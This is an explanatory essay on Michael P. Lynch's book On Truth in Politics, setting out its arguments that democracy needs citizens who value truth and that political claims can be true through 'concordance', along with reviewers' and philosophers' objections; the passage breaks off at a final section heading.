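# Michael P. Lynch's On Truth in Politics: Why Democracy Demands It

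## What is On Truth in Politics, and how was it received?

*On Truth in Politics: Why Democracy Demands It* (2025) is a book by the American philosopher Michael Patrick Lynch, who teaches at the University of Connecticut. Lynch argues for two claims. The first, reflected in the subtitle, is that a democracy depends on citizens who value truth, meaning that they want their political beliefs to be true and not just popular with their own side. The second is that when people disagree over what their society should do, some of them can be right and others wrong, although political claims are not true in quite the same way as claims about rocks or trees.

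Princeton University Press published the 264-page book on 15 April 2025 for general readers and scholars. The London Review Bookshop gives the British publication date as 10 June. The book has an introduction, titled "While Darkness Still Prevails", and two parts. Valeriia Shaliakhina's review for the Review of Democracy, *Michael Patrick Lynch Warns* (2026), describes the first part as a defence of truth's role in democracy. Lynch begins it with the Twitbookians, imagined people who say only what their allies will approve of and their enemies will condemn. He also argues throughout with John Rawls and Richard Rorty, two philosophers who thought that democratic politics did not need a concept of truth. In the second part he asks what political truth could be, and looks for an answer between the view that political truths exist to be discovered, like scientific data, and the view that a majority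 creates them by voting. A final chapter covers present threats and possible ways to resist them, such as education open to rich and poor, independent journalism and the responsible use of AI.

According to Shaliakhina, Lynch treats the political and the philosophical question as inseparable. Someone could accept his answer to the first and reject his answer to the second. A citizen might care a great deal about getting the facts on climate right and still think that "we should tax carbon" only expresses a preference. But if political claims could not be true, aiming at truth in politics would only require citizens to get their background facts right. Whoever had the most votes or the loudest voice would decide what to do about those facts.

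### The work behind the book

Lynch has been writing about truth for nearly thirty years. He received his doctorate from Syracuse University in 1995 and published his first book, *Truth in Context*, in 1998. He moved to the University of Connecticut in 2004 and, according to his curriculum vitae, ran its humanities institute from 2014 to 2023.

Of Lynch's earlier books, *Truth as One and Many* (2009) matters most for the theory of political truth. Philosophers have long disputed whether a true belief is one that corresponds to reality or one that coheres with other beliefs. Deflationists think that truth has no hidden nature for them to dispute. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* placed the book in this debate and not in the separate literature on the logical paradoxes. Lynch is a pluralist about truth. He treats it as a functional concept, defined by the job it does, and leaves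 open what does the job. A heart and a bicycle pump are both pumps, though they work by different means. Similarly, a belief about trees might be true because it matches the trees, and a moral belief because of something else.

In Lynch's earlier work, what made moral beliefs true was concordance, which is roughly lasting support from reasons that hold together and are themselves true. In the talk *The elusiveness of concordance*, Jeremy Wyatt (2026), a philosopher who has co-edited and co-written work with Lynch, traces the moral version of this idea to 2009 and the political version to *On Truth in Politics*. The idea also appeared between the two, in *Speaking Truth*, a short essay on a University of Connecticut site that goes back to a 2016 piece in *The Skeptical Razor*. There Lynch allows that the stories people tell about justice can be true, provided they also fit the evidence.

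Lynch has also written books for a wider public. According to his *Books* page, *The Internet of Us* (2016) describes the paradox that people process more information than ever, and faster, while reasoning and understanding less. *Know-It-All Society* (2019) is about political arrogance, the belief among members of one camp that they have nothing to learn from the other. It won the National Council of Teachers of English's George Orwell Award for honesty and clarity in public language.

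Lynch then tried out much of the new book in papers, whose titles give a fair idea of its contents: "Power, Bald-faced Lies and Contempt for Truth" (2021), "Memes, Misinformation and Political Meaning" (2022) and "Political Skepticism, Bias and Epistemic Colonization" (2023). In 2022 he was also lecturing on "Truth and the Facebookians", whom he had renamed the Twitbookians by 2024. *Truth over Democracy or Democracy over Truth?* (Lynch 2024) is very close to the book. In it, Lynch says that Rorty would deny "a main thesis of this book", namely that it matters to democratic politics whether people aim to believe what is true. The paper isn't discussing any book at that point, so the phrase must have come from the manuscript. The paper is therefore a good guide to the first part of the book, though not a substitute for it.

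Shortly before publication, Lynch also wrote two articles for *Psychology Today* (University of Connecticut, *Michael Lynch*, 2025). In one he explains why everything has come to seem political. In the other he attacks Meta, Facebook's owner, for giving up its fact-checking programme.

### Arendt's quarrel between truth and politics

The starting point is "Truth and Politics", a 1967 essay by the German-born political theorist Hannah Arendt. Lynch's *Truth as a Democratic Value* (2021), the main forerunner of the book's first part, opens by asking what truth has to do with politics. Lynch writes that common sense suggests "not much", and he quotes Arendt's remark that the two are "on rather bad terms with each other". Arendt worried that politics might by its nature be at war with truth, and she suspected that the war was getting worse.

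The hostility Arendt described is mutual. People in power have an obvious motive to deny inconvenient facts. Facts about past events are easy to lose because they rest on witnesses, whom a government can silence, and records, which it can burn. Arendt did not blame this on a few bad rulers. David Bromwich, in *The Evolution of the Political Lie*, quotes her statement that truthfulness "has never been counted among the political virtues", and attributes her acceptance of lying politicians to her understanding of what a political community is.

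But truth is also awkward for politics, because facts are not negotiable and remain true even when a majority dislikes them. Arendt contrasted what she called truth's despotic character with political life, in which people with different opinions talk to one another. *Lies and the Law*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that draws on Arendt, extends this reasoning to conclude that any movement against the status quo must be somewhat loose about the boundary between truth and lies, then questions whether Arendt's examples fit the United States today.

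In the 2024 paper, Lynch grants that kings and dictators have always used appeals to "the will of God" or to the way reality must be as cover, and he traces the association between truth and authoritarian rule back to Plato, who wanted those with knowledge to rule. But he argues that the association is historical, and that nothing in the idea of political truth logically commits anyone to authoritarian rule. He agrees with Arendt only in part. The philosopher Walter Horn, in *Michael Lynch*, a review for the online magazine 3:16 AM, notes that Lynch finds a division she drew between kinds of truth self-defeating (pp. 76–77).

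### Truth, political propositions and democratic politics

Lynch wants citizens to value true belief, whereas Arendt's remark about the political virtues concerns truthfulness, which is a matter of saying what one believes. One of the 2024 paper's examples is the claim that mask mandates lower the rate of infection. Whether it is true depends on how infections spread, whatever anyone thinks. If the mandates do work, someone who accepts the claim has a true belief, and a minister who sincerely announces that they do nothing is wrong but not lying. A country of honest people could therefore still fail to value truth, if none of them ever checked anything. Lynch adds that nobody can simply decide to believe truths, so people have to pursue them indirectly, by looking for evidence and reasons.

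The second part of the book centres on claims that Lynch calls "political propositions". Wyatt quotes the book's definition of these as the propositions people arrive at when they explicitly consider "what society should do" in the face of collective problems (p. 28). One example, which Lynch thinks is true, is that every adult citizen should be able to vote. The claim that carbon emissions contribute to climate change is not a political proposition, because it is about the physical world, even though people fight over it.

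People ordinarily use the word "political" in two senses, which the 2024 paper separates. In the narrow sense, a judgment is political when it is about what society ought to do. In the wide sense, it is political when it has what Lynch calls political meaning, the sum of the contributions to politics that a community perceives in it, such as the loyalties it seems to express and the actions it seems to license. Speakers cannot opt out of this meaning, because it depends on how others take their remarks. Any claim can acquire it. Lynch points out that in Orwell's *1984*, even "two and two make four" becomes a challenge to the Party.

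The statement that the last US presidential election was rigged is a claim about what happened. It has a great deal of political meaning, but it is not a political proposition by the definition on page 28. Horn nevertheless takes Lynch's special account of political truth to apply to it.

In the 2024 paper, Lynch uses "democratic politics" to mean inclusive, representative and respectful deliberation between free and equal people about what society ought to do. People can engage in it outside any official body. Neighbours who meet to argue over whether the town should reopen a school, and who answer each other's objections, are practising it even if the council ignores them. If the town instead settles the matter by a carefully counted vote, after a campaign in which each side only jeered at the other, it has followed a democratic procedure with hardly any democratic politics. Lynch calls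 a system that decides things by vote a democracy "in the formal sense", and he accepts that such a system could continue among people with no interest in truth. The subtitle's claim that democracy demands truth is therefore narrower than it may seem, because it applies to deliberation and not to the counting of votes.

### The reviews

Most published reviews of *On Truth in Politics* are favourable. In *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, John Capps (2025) reads the book as a defence of both pluralism about truth and truth's importance to a shared political future. He finds it "all pretty convincing" and calls it "essential reading" for anyone who wants to preserve both democracy and contact with reality. Jeff Roquen, in the *LSE Review of Books*, judged it "timely and thoughtful", and G. John Ikenberry wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Lynch makes an eloquent case. Roquen's and Ikenberry's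 judgments appear as extracts on a bookseller's page, so they are poor evidence of what else the reviewers thought. *Choice* and *Library Journal*, which advise libraries on what to buy, both highly recommended the book. *Library Journal* praised the writing as accessible and noted Lynch's interest in democracy as people practise it.

Horn is the outlier, even though he repeatedly calls Lynch a political ally. He lists statements in the book that he thinks everyone should accept, such as that the facts about disease do not depend on anybody's politics and that liking a proposition does not make it true. But he calls the thesis underlying them "completely wrongheaded" about both truth and democracy. He takes democracy to be self-government, with or without deliberation, and truth to be correspondence with the world, whether the subject is politics or the weather. Horn also doubts that the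 book will find many readers who did not already believe that truth is good for public policy. He is probably right about the general public, but this objection matters less for a book whose main opponents are philosophers. Rorty, for example, wrote that he could not see what adding truth to the list of political goals would change.

Shaliakhina is warmer and finds Lynch extremely convincing on what has gone wrong, but has a more practical reservation, which is that his remedies remain aspirations. Shaliakhina still recommends the book to political philosophers and disinformation researchers. Wyatt, whose talk criticizes one theory rather than judging the whole book, argues that concordance does not help anyone trying to find out which political claims are true.

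Social science journals have also reviewed the book. Dwight Wilson's review, also titled *On Truth in Politics*, appeared in the *International Social Science Review* on 3 October 2025, and *Political Theory* ran a joint *Book Review* of Lynch's book and Linda Zerilli's *A Democratic Theory of Truth*. The pairing makes sense because both authors draw on Arendt but reach different conclusions. In the University of Chicago's *A new book argues that greater engagement, not agreement, is the ultimate democratic goal*, Zerilli says that denying the truth is a grave danger to democracy, but so is an idea of objective truth that treats citizens' opinions as worthless. She is more concerned about the loss of public spaces where people can debate their differing opinions than about citizens mistaking falsehoods for truths. Lynch could agree with much of this. His Twitbookians would be in the same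 trouble even if most of their posts happened to be true, because they would have posted them whether or not they were true.

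## Why would a democracy need citizens who value truth?

The Twitbookians post only what suits their own side, a habit Lynch calls the Rule of Conformity. Most of them follow it without knowing it, just as people follow rules of grammar they couldn't state. They call their opinions sincere and true, and they often talk about evidence. But they consult only sources that suit their own side, because those sources supply posts their allies will like. Lynch suspects that they may not even have stable political beliefs.

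Lynch thinks people like the Twitbookians lose several things that democratic politics needs. One is the idea of progress. If they swing from opposing a new school to supporting it, they can't call the change an improvement, because their only standard is what their side likes, and that is what changed. They also lose basic epistemic respect for each other, since someone who posts a slogan to please friends gives an opponent no reason to believe it. They lose equality too, because opponents become people to herd like sheep or lead like children. The Twitbookians may still vote, but Lynch concludes that a society without truth as a goal is arguably less democratic "just on that basis". According to Shaliakhina, he argues that the more a country's politics resembles theirs, the less democratic it becomes.

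Lynch also appeals to his readers' reactions. They recognise themselves in the Twitbookians and are repelled, and he takes this to show that a politics that aims at truth differs from one that only talks about it. But readers may be recoiling from the Twitbookians' closed-mindedness and contempt rather than their indifference to truth. Rorty, the target of the parable, wanted citizens to be more honest, charitable, patient and inclusive, and only denied that adding truth to the list would make a difference. A fairer test would be a community with all of Rorty's virtues that lacked only the aim of believing what is true. An example is a town meeting where people listen carefully, answer every objection and stop when nobody has any more. The question is whether it would matter if they didn't also want to be right.

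### The argument from respect

In his 2021 chapter, Lynch defends the value of truth without using the Twitbookians. He asks whether democracies, simply as democracies, have a political interest in their citizens believing what is true, whatever the subject. A government clearly has reason to want people to know how a virus spreads, but it is harder to say why it should care about true belief in general.

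Lynch rejects the answer that true belief, like income, is what Rawls called a primary social good, something that free and equal citizens need and that the state should share out fairly. A man who spends all day adding one to numbers will have more true beliefs than almost anybody (that 245,719 plus one is 245,720, for instance), but he will have gained nothing that a state should care about. The state also could not hand out true beliefs, because they are in people's minds. It is hard to see how a law could protect true beliefs without protecting false ones too. And while people mostly agree on what counts as income, in a free society they will always dispute who has the truth.

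Lynch therefore starts with the pursuit of truth instead of its possession. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A democracy owes every citizen basic respect as a person. Nobody has to earn this, whereas an expert does have to earn admiration.
2. Persons are reasoners as well as moral agents. Respecting them therefore includes basic epistemic respect, which means treating them as able to take part in giving and asking for reasons, whatever they happen to know.
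3. A state fails to treat citizens this way if it unfairly denies them the means of finding things out, such as schooling or the concepts they would need to understand a public problem.
4. These means are reliable social-epistemic practices, such as replicating experiments or checking sources. A state can protect them and widen access to them, and democracies already do so through public education, a free press and academic freedom.
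5. Fair access to these practices is therefore a primary social good, and the pursuit of truth is a democratic value.
6. To be valuable is to be worth valuing, and something is worth valuing if it is worth pursuing. True belief is politically worth pursuing, so it is politically valuable.

Lynch calls the last step the bootstrapping argument, because true belief gets its political value from the value of pursuing it. He compares this to climbing a mountain, which can be worth doing for the climb itself as well as for what is at the top.

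But the value of a pursuit doesn't always pass to its goal. Parents might organise a treasure hunt because running around outdoors is good for children. The game works only if the children want the plastic coins, but the coins are worthless. Similarly, the search for truth could be worth protecting even if its results had no political value. Lynch can reply that he only needs truth to be worth *valuing*, and that the children's wanting the coins is part of what makes the treasure hunt good. That is a fair defence, but then "true belief is politically valuable" means little more than that it is good for a democracy if people care about true belief.

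One can also ask why respect requires a state to give people access to "reliable" practices, which tend to reach the truth, and not to astrology. Presumably this is because people who want to find something out want the truth about it, and giving them a horoscope instead would be insulting. This answer assumes that truth already matters to people before politics comes into it. Lynch can accept that, since he allows that truth may be worth valuing for its own sake and only has to avoid assuming at the outset that it has *political* value. So the argument isn't circular, but it involves less bootstrapping than its name suggests, because the political value comes from respecting an interest that citizens already have.

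A bigger gap is that the first five steps put obligations only on the state. A country could have excellent schools and newspapers, open to everyone, and still be full of Twitbookians who use them only to find points against their opponents. Its government would have shown every citizen basic epistemic respect. To conclude that *citizens* have to value truth, Lynch needs the idea from his 2024 paper that they owe this respect to one another. That is plausible for people who argue about politics, but less obvious for someone who votes and never tries to persuade anybody.

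### Rawls and what everyone can accept

Rawls thought that free people would always disagree about religion and morality, and that a fair society should therefore rest on principles that all reasonable citizens could accept. He put forward his own theory of justice as reasonable but did not claim it was true. The philosophers David Estlund and Joshua Cohen both read him as keeping the concept of truth out of public justification more generally. If they are right, his view has the odd consequence that a minister who restricted public gatherings during an epidemic could not justify the restrictions by pointing out that the epidemiologists' findings were true.

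Weithman (2025), in *Public Deliberation, Public Reason, and Concern for Truth*, argues that such readings confuse how Rawls presented his theory with what he asked of citizens. Rawls said nothing about the truth of his principles because he hoped to win over both people who think principles of justice can't be true or false and people who think God made them true. Citizens can still argue from what they believe to be true, including their religion, provided that in due course they also offer reasons suited to people who don't share those beliefs. When Rawls discussed how constitutions work in practice, he wrote that "here the concept of truth applies". On Weithman's reading, Rawls ruled out treating the truth of a doctrine as enough to make it a good reason in public debate.

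If Weithman is right, Rawls could accept most of the first part of Lynch's book, including nearly all of the argument from respect. That argument borrows Rawls's idea of a primary good and never requires "we should tax carbon" to be true. Their main disagreement is over political propositions. Lynch thinks some of them are true, while Rawls thought a theory meant for everyone should not take sides on whether they can be. Lynch could say that there is no standard for progress without political truth, but he would then have to show why Rawls's standard, what reasonable citizens could accept, isn't good enough.

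### Rorty and aiming at truth

Rorty argued that you cannot aim at something unless you would recognise it once you had it. Nobody can be certain that a belief is true, but people can find out whether anyone around them still has objections. He concluded that they should try to justify their beliefs to one another and drop truth as a further goal. Rorty allowed that the word "true" is useful as a warning, rather like "danger". Saying that a belief is justified but might not be true reminds people that some future audience may not accept it.

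Lynch replies by comparing truth with happiness. "Seek to be happy!" is useless advice, but people do seek happiness through things that tend to bring it, like friendships and satisfying jobs. In the same way, they can seek true beliefs by seeking evidence. The comparison shows that people can pursue a goal indirectly. It doesn't answer Rorty's premise that people can't tell when they have reached the truth, because people can usually tell when they are happy.

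A jury would be a better comparison. Jurors try to convict only the guilty, and although they usually never find out whether they succeeded, the aim still affects what they do. Suppose all twelve have agreed to convict, and then one realises that the main witness could not have seen the street from where she was standing. A juror who wants the right verdict has a reason to mention this, while one who only wants agreement has a reason to keep quiet. Rorty would say that honesty is enough to make the juror speak up. But honest people don't mention everything they notice, and this is worth mentioning because it bears on whether the defendant did it.

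Lynch's *Truth and Freedom*, an essay for a journal issue about Rorty, gives two replies that do address the premise. The first is that agreement is no easier to recognise than truth, since it is very hard to discover what everyone in a society thinks, even about mundane things. In the 2021 chapter he adds that it can be hard to tell agreement from obedience to whoever has the guns. The second reply, which seems decisive, is that people worry about objections they haven't heard yet because some of those objections might be right. Rorty could say that a future audience might be better informed, but it is difficult to explain why that would matter without appealing to truth.

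It is therefore harder to imagine a town meeting that has all of Rorty's virtues without valuing truth. If the people there listen to objections because the objections might be right, they already value truth. Rorty may be correct that telling them to aim at truth would change nothing, but only because they already aim at it.

Rorty also believed that if people take care of freedom, truth will take care of itself. In the book, Lynch answers that it can't while conspiracy theories and denial are widespread (p. 8). This is a different kind of disagreement, about what happens in free societies, and no argument about the concept of truth could settle it. In the 2024 paper, Lynch argues that political values and values about knowledge are too entangled for either to be the foundation of the other, so he doesn't put truth before freedom either.

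### Rule by those who know

If some political propositions are true, some people presumably know more of them than others do. Plato concluded that those people should rule. John Stuart Mill wanted the votes of the educated to count for more, and Jason Brennan has argued more recently that uninformed citizens should not have authority over political decisions. Lynch points out that people have used opposite theories of truth to defend the right of a few to speak for everyone. Plato's rulers detect truths that would hold without them, whereas on some religious views there are no political truths until God lays them down.

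Lynch's main answer, which comes from Estlund, is that knowing more than other people doesn't by itself give you authority over them. A doctor may know what would lower a patient's blood pressure and still have no right to force the pills on her. Anyone who wants experts to rule has to explain what else gives them authority. Estlund also raises the problem of "knowing the knowers". Even if there were experts on what society should do, citizens could not identify them without a political fight, because anyone who claims to know what is best for everybody invites suspicion of bias. Lynch also draws a lesson from the history of slavery and colonialism, that people who proclaim fine principles often act for their own comfort and that even honest guardians will later become corrupt.

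All this shows that the existence of political truths doesn't by itself imply that those who know them should rule. It doesn't refute someone like Brennan, who offers further premises. Nor does basic epistemic respect, even though citizens are entitled to it whatever they know. A country could let everyone speak, listen to them all with respect, and then count each graduate's vote twice, much as Mill wanted. To rule that out, Lynch has to require equal votes as well as equal standing in the debate.

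### Horn's objection

Horn thinks democracy is little more than equal votes. He takes self-government to mean that the government sincerely tries to give people what they ask for and gives everyone's choices equal weight. This requires certain freedoms, such as speech and assembly, but not wisdom. If the citizens are cruel or stupid, their democracy will probably be too. They also don't have to vote for what they think is best. Horn sees nothing undemocratic in supporting a sister-in-law for city office because her victory would annoy a cousin, or because of a rash promise.

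Horn therefore thinks that Lynch reached his conclusion by building it into his definitions. He complains that Lynch makes deliberation part of what "democratic" means, bypassing the substantial literature on how far deliberation benefits democracies, and then makes an interest in truth part of what "deliberation" means. Horn dislikes the term "formal democracy" for the same reason. In his view, making policy by vote just is democracy, once the details are properly spelled out. Calling it "formal" suggests that a country could have it without being a real democracy, and that a real democracy might not need to let people vote on policy.

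Horn grants that knowledge helps people get what they want, but points out that it does so under any kind of government. He imagines a fairly benevolent dictator who asks randomly chosen subjects for advice and follows it about three-fifths of the time. The country would be better off if its people were well informed, but it still wouldn't be governing itself.

Lynch's distinction between democratic politics and formal democracy deals with part of this. The 2024 paper explicitly allows the Twitbookians a representative democracy, so Horn overstates Lynch's position, at least in that paper, when he takes him to hold that there can't be any democracy without the search for knowledge. But Lynch goes beyond the practice he has defined and says that a *society* without truth as a goal is less democratic. If "less democratic" only means that the society does less of the kind of deliberating Lynch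 prefers, Horn can agree and consider the point unimportant. If it means that the society has less of what people want when they want democracy, Lynch has to argue that deliberation is part of what they want.

The 2021 chapter has the beginnings of such an argument. In a note, Lynch says that someone can accept that democracies have an interest in promoting deliberation without defining democracy by it. He starts there from respect for persons, which Horn's demand for equal treatment seems to presuppose.

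Suppose a government discovers that a town's water is contaminated and hides the results. The townspeople then vote to spend less on testing the water, and the government cuts the spending. The townspeople are equals and got exactly what they asked for, but it would be strange to say that they had governed themselves. Horn could add open records and a free press to his list of freedoms. He would then be conceding that access to the means of finding things out is part of democracy, which is most of what the argument from respect establishes. He would not be conceding that anyone has to use that access, and he seems to be right about this. If the results were on the town's website and nobody looked, the vote would be foolish but still fully democratic.

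### Would a causal claim work better?

Lynch could instead claim that indifference to truth gradually erodes democracy, including voting. This would be harder to establish than a definition, but Horn could not dismiss it by defining democracy differently.

Horn finds the idea somewhat plausible, but he doubts it and doesn't think Lynch is interested in it. His counterexample is a movement that cares little for truth but keeps holding occasional elections, because holding elections that have little effect gives it the most power. This is an odd counterexample, because if the elections have little effect, people aren't getting what they ask for, and by Horn's own definition the country is no longer much of a democracy.

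Lynch does make a causal claim at the end of the 2021 chapter, that devaluing the pursuit of truth can only bring a devaluing of democracy with it. He doesn't say much about how, but it could happen through elections, which only settle anything if the losers accept the count. People who care whether the count was accurate can accept a result they hate, whereas Twitbookians would accept a result only if their side had won.

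A causal claim would need evidence, however, beginning with evidence that many citizens are indifferent to truth. In *The Politics of Post-Truth*, Michael Hannon quotes Lynch as one of several people who say we are living through an "epistemological crisis", and he is sceptical. Hannon thinks most voters believe what they say about politics, find it obviously true and are puzzled that anyone disagrees. Some political statements are probably just cheering for a team, though nobody has established how common this is. One in seven Americans has said that Barack Obama is the Antichrist, and Hannon doubts that they all believe it.

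Hannon's description of voters doesn't refute Lynch, because the Twitbookians also insist that their views are true. But it does show how hard Twitbookians would be to identify in real life. Asking people in a survey whether they care about truth would be useless. Researchers would have to see whether people change their minds when good evidence favours the other side, and then whether democracies decline where fewer people do. Even then, the causation could run the other way, because people whose votes make no difference have little reason to find out the facts.

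## How can a political claim be true?

Citizens can aim at the truth about whether to tax carbon only if there is a truth about it. In the second part of the book, Lynch tries to explain what such a truth could be.

### Finding political truths or voting for them

Lynch rejects two views, which Shaliakhina calls naive realism and radical constructivism. Naive realists think political truths already exist for us to find, while radical constructivists think the majority creates them by voting.

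Naive realism goes naturally with the correspondence theory, which says that a belief is true if it matches the facts. In *Speaking Truth*, Lynch compares such beliefs to road maps. He thinks the comparison works for beliefs about roads and bridges but not for "deporting immigrants is morally wrong", because nobody could verify that in a lab. This argument is weak, since nobody could verify in a lab that Caesar crossed the Rubicon either.

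Lynch had a better argument in *Truth as One and Many*. As Stewart Shapiro explains in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Lynch held that beliefs can correspond to things only if our minds respond causally to those things. Cats cause thoughts about cats, but wrongness and the number seven don't seem to cause thoughts. So correspondence can't be what makes every true belief true, which is known as the scope problem. Shapiro replies that simple versions of this test exclude too much. Nitrogen is always around us without making us think of it, yet a claim about the nitrogen in a tyre is as factual as one about cats. Covering nitrogen would take a more sophisticated theory of correspondence, and Shapiro thinks we can't yet say what that theory would leave out.

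Shaliakhina reports that the book also objects to naive realism because it leaves out how far justice, rights and equality depend on human practices and values. That dependence isn't enough to refute naive realism, because marriage also depends on human practices and "they are married" can still match the facts. Lynch must also claim that no ordinary fact of this kind settles what a society *should* do.

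In the 2024 paper, Lynch defines constructivism as the view that a political proposition is true if and only if the majority of voters endorses it. He argues that endorsement is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. To show that it isn't necessary, he imagines a society that has always let every adult citizen vote because people take for granted the proposition that every adult citizen should be able to. They have never debated it or voted on it. Lynch thinks the proposition is true, but by the constructivist definition it can't be.

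A constructivist could reply that people who take something for granted do endorse it. But Lynch also makes a more general point, which holds even if they do. A society needs some view about who should vote before it can have a majority of voters. In 1959 Swiss men voted about two to one against giving women the vote in national elections, and in 1971 they voted about two to one in favour. The definition implies that Swiss women should not have had the vote in 1959 and should have had it in 1971, and on both occasions only men's opinions counted.

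To show that endorsement isn't sufficient, Lynch imagines a perfectly fair election won by a candidate who promises to abolish the legislature and rule by decree. By the definition, this is what the society should do. A constructivist could call the result morally wrong but politically correct. Lynch finds this distinction spurious and bizarre, and he seems right. A citizen can accept the count and still say the next morning that the country has made a terrible mistake, but under the definition the count is the only thing she could dispute.

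But few philosophers defend the idea that a majority vote determines what is true, and Lynch says even Rorty didn't. A more careful constructivist would say that political truths are what people would agree on if they inquired well enough for long enough. This is much closer to Lynch's own view.

### What Lynch takes from Peirce

It is also close to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's view of truth in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) explains that Peirce took a true belief to be one that would hold up however long people investigated. Nobody has to finish the investigation, and people don't actually have to agree. In 1901 he called truth a "concordance" between a statement and the ideal limit that endless investigation would approach.

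Lynch keeps the word and the idea of lasting support, but changes what has to agree with what. In a passage that Wyatt quotes, Lynch says political propositions are true when they belong to a coherent vision of human practices that "also concords with the facts outside of politics" (p. 6).

Lynch also limits the idea to certain subjects, in keeping with his pluralism. His 2009 book uses a few truisms to describe the role of truth: a belief is true if and only if things are as the believer takes them to be, it is correct to believe what is true, and true beliefs are a worthy goal of inquiry. In that book, a lasting kind of coherence plays this role for moral beliefs, and *On Truth in Politics* applies the same idea to politics.

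### Building up concordance

Wyatt sets out the book's definitions in order, and a single claim, "we should tax carbon", can serve to illustrate them all.

The first definition is of a framework, a system of propositions that a responsible community has available and has good grounds for (p. 166). A framework for thinking about carbon might include the propositions that burning coal warms the climate, that people buy less of something when its price rises, and that polluters should pay for the damage they do. Five features make a framework more coherent:

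- Its propositions explain and support one another, and none of them undermines another. "Polluters should pay" supports a charge on coal, whereas "governments should never use taxes to change behaviour" would undermine it.
- It reliably predicts what people will have good grounds to believe later, for example about emissions once a tax is in force.
- It is simple, without special exceptions that are there only to rescue it, such as an unexplained exemption for airlines.
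- It is complete, meaning that for every relevant proposition it contains either that proposition or its negation. A framework that had nothing to say about farms would be less complete.
- It is consistent.

Coherence is a matter of degree, and a proposition coheres with a framework if adding it would make the framework more coherent on balance. A coherent reason for the tax, such as "Polluters should pay", is a proposition that counts in favour of the tax and coheres with some framework.

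This is a low bar, because people can make almost any story coherent. In *Speaking Truth*, Lynch grants that white supremacists may be able to tell an internally coherent story about what they value. He therefore adds two requirements. The first is supercoherence. A proposition is supercoherent if, at some stage of inquiry, there are coherent reasons for it that stay coherent and undefeated through every later stage and every improvement of the framework. Suppose people support "polluters should pay" because it is unfair to make others bear the cost of your smoke. For the claim to be supercoherent, that reason has to survive whatever they learn later, including, perhaps, that the poorest households would pay the most.

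The last requirement is truth. "We should tax carbon" is concordant if a framework of supercoherent reasons supports believing it and those reasons are true. A political proposition is true if and only if it is concordant, although Wyatt notes that the book's version is a little more nuanced. Because the reasons must be true, the story they form has to fit the world. The white supremacists' story fails because it relies on claims about intelligence that would have to match measurable facts, and don't.

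As Wyatt states it, the definition has a problem with conflicting reasons. Suppose a tax would cut emissions but raise poor people's heating bills. The first effect is a reason for the tax and the second is a reason against it, and both reasons could survive all later inquiry. The tax claim and its negation could then both be concordant, and so both true, unless "reasons to believe" means reasons that are *sufficient* once everything is taken into account. Lynch presumably means sufficient reasons. But then somebody has to weigh emissions against heating bills, and "lower emissions matter more here" looks like another political claim.

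### Wyatt's regress

Wyatt's objection also depends on how political claims lead to other political claims. His example is the claim that universities should not have diversity programmes, but the argument is the same for any policy.

Suppose Maria wants to find out whether "we should tax carbon" is concordant. Her reasons will include political ones, such as "polluters should pay". To show that this reason is supercoherent, she needs further reasons, some of them also political, and she has to check that they cohere with a framework, which includes being consistent with everything in it. Wyatt takes two propositions to be consistent if they could both be true. But for a political proposition, to be true is to be concordant. So Maria has to ask whether each of these further reasons could be concordant, which means asking whether there could be supercoherent reasons for it. Those reasons would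 need the same check, and so on, so she never reaches an answer.

Wyatt concludes that nobody can directly determine whether a political claim is concordant. Maria could find out that the claim is true and then infer that it is concordant, but by then she wouldn't need to know. He therefore calls concordance "an idle wheel" in political inquiry.

Wyatt considers two replies. The first is that Maria's reasons might at some point become purely moral, so she could stop checking political ones. He answers that Lynch's earlier book also explains moral truth by concordance, so she would face a similar regress. The second is that the reasons at one level might turn up again at another. Wyatt answers that if they repeat only in part, there are always new reasons to check, and if they repeat completely, Maria returns to a question she hasn't answered yet.

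The treadmill is less of a problem for Lynch than Wyatt suggests. If beliefs support one another like the answers in a crossword, we should expect that Maria can't confirm one before looking at the others. The step about consistency is also doubtful, because people can usually tell that two claims are compatible without a theory of what would make either of them true. Maria can see that "polluters should pay" doesn't contradict "poor households should get help with heating" without asking whether either is concordant.

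But the same problem arises more directly. Concordance requires true reasons. If some of those reasons are political, their truth consists in concordance, which requires more true reasons, and so on. The problem concerns what makes political claims true as well as how anyone finds out whether they are. If every political claim is true partly because others are, it is unclear what makes any of them true in the first place. Facts alone can't make them true, because the fact that heatwaves kill people, for example, doesn't imply that anyone should pay for anything.

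Shapiro raised a related regress in 2009, about claims that a framework is coherent. If such a claim is true because it coheres with a second framework, the same question arises about the second framework. Lynch can avoid this regress, since a pluralist can say that claims about coherence are true by correspondence. He can't say the same about "polluters should pay" without giving up concordance for at least some political claims.

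### Does a theory of truth have to provide a test?

Even without a regress, nobody could check that a reason will survive every later stage of inquiry. Lynch more or less admits this in *Speaking Truth*, where he describes truth as a distant target that is difficult to know you have hit. This counts against his theory if it is meant to help people find political truths, but it may not if the theory is only meant to say what political truth is. People could identify water for thousands of years before chemists discovered that it is H₂O. Similarly, political truth could consist in concordance even if nobody ever found a political truth by looking for concordance.

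Wyatt can't object that Lynch provides no test, because his own alternative doesn't provide one either. He favours deflationism, which he thinks Lynch rejects without strong reasons. On this view, all we need to say about the truth of political claims is that the proposition that p is true if and only if p. To find out whether it is true that we should tax carbon, you try to work out whether we should tax carbon. Wyatt has long wanted less from truth than Lynch does. His doctoral thesis, *Pluralism and the Absence of Truth* (2014), which Lynch supervised, argued that truth doesn't exist, although many truth-like properties do.

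His objection has to be that concordance is a complicated property that explains nothing. Lynch thinks it explains why political truth can't be independent of all possible evidence, why a claim can have purely political reasons behind it and still be false, and why political truths depend on human practices. Wyatt expects a deflationist to explain all this with a good theory of political *reality*, meaning a theory of what it is for a society to be one that should tax carbon.

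This is a version of an older objection to pluralism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* (2012) quotes Mark Sainsbury's suggestion that the differences between trees, cruelty and humour explain more than different kinds of truth would. A footballer can score from a corner or off an opponent's foot, but nobody concludes that there are several kinds of goal. According to the entry, pluralists have yet to answer this objection adequately.

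The objection is good, but Lynch could accept it without losing much. He could say that "we should tax carbon" is true just in case we should tax carbon, and then offer concordance as an account of what it is for something to be what we should do. Wyatt hasn't supplied the theory of political reality he needs. The deflationary formula can't replace it, because someone who thinks political claims only express preferences can accept the formula too. The regress would also reappear in the new theory if what we should do depended on other things we should do.

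### One kind of truth for everything

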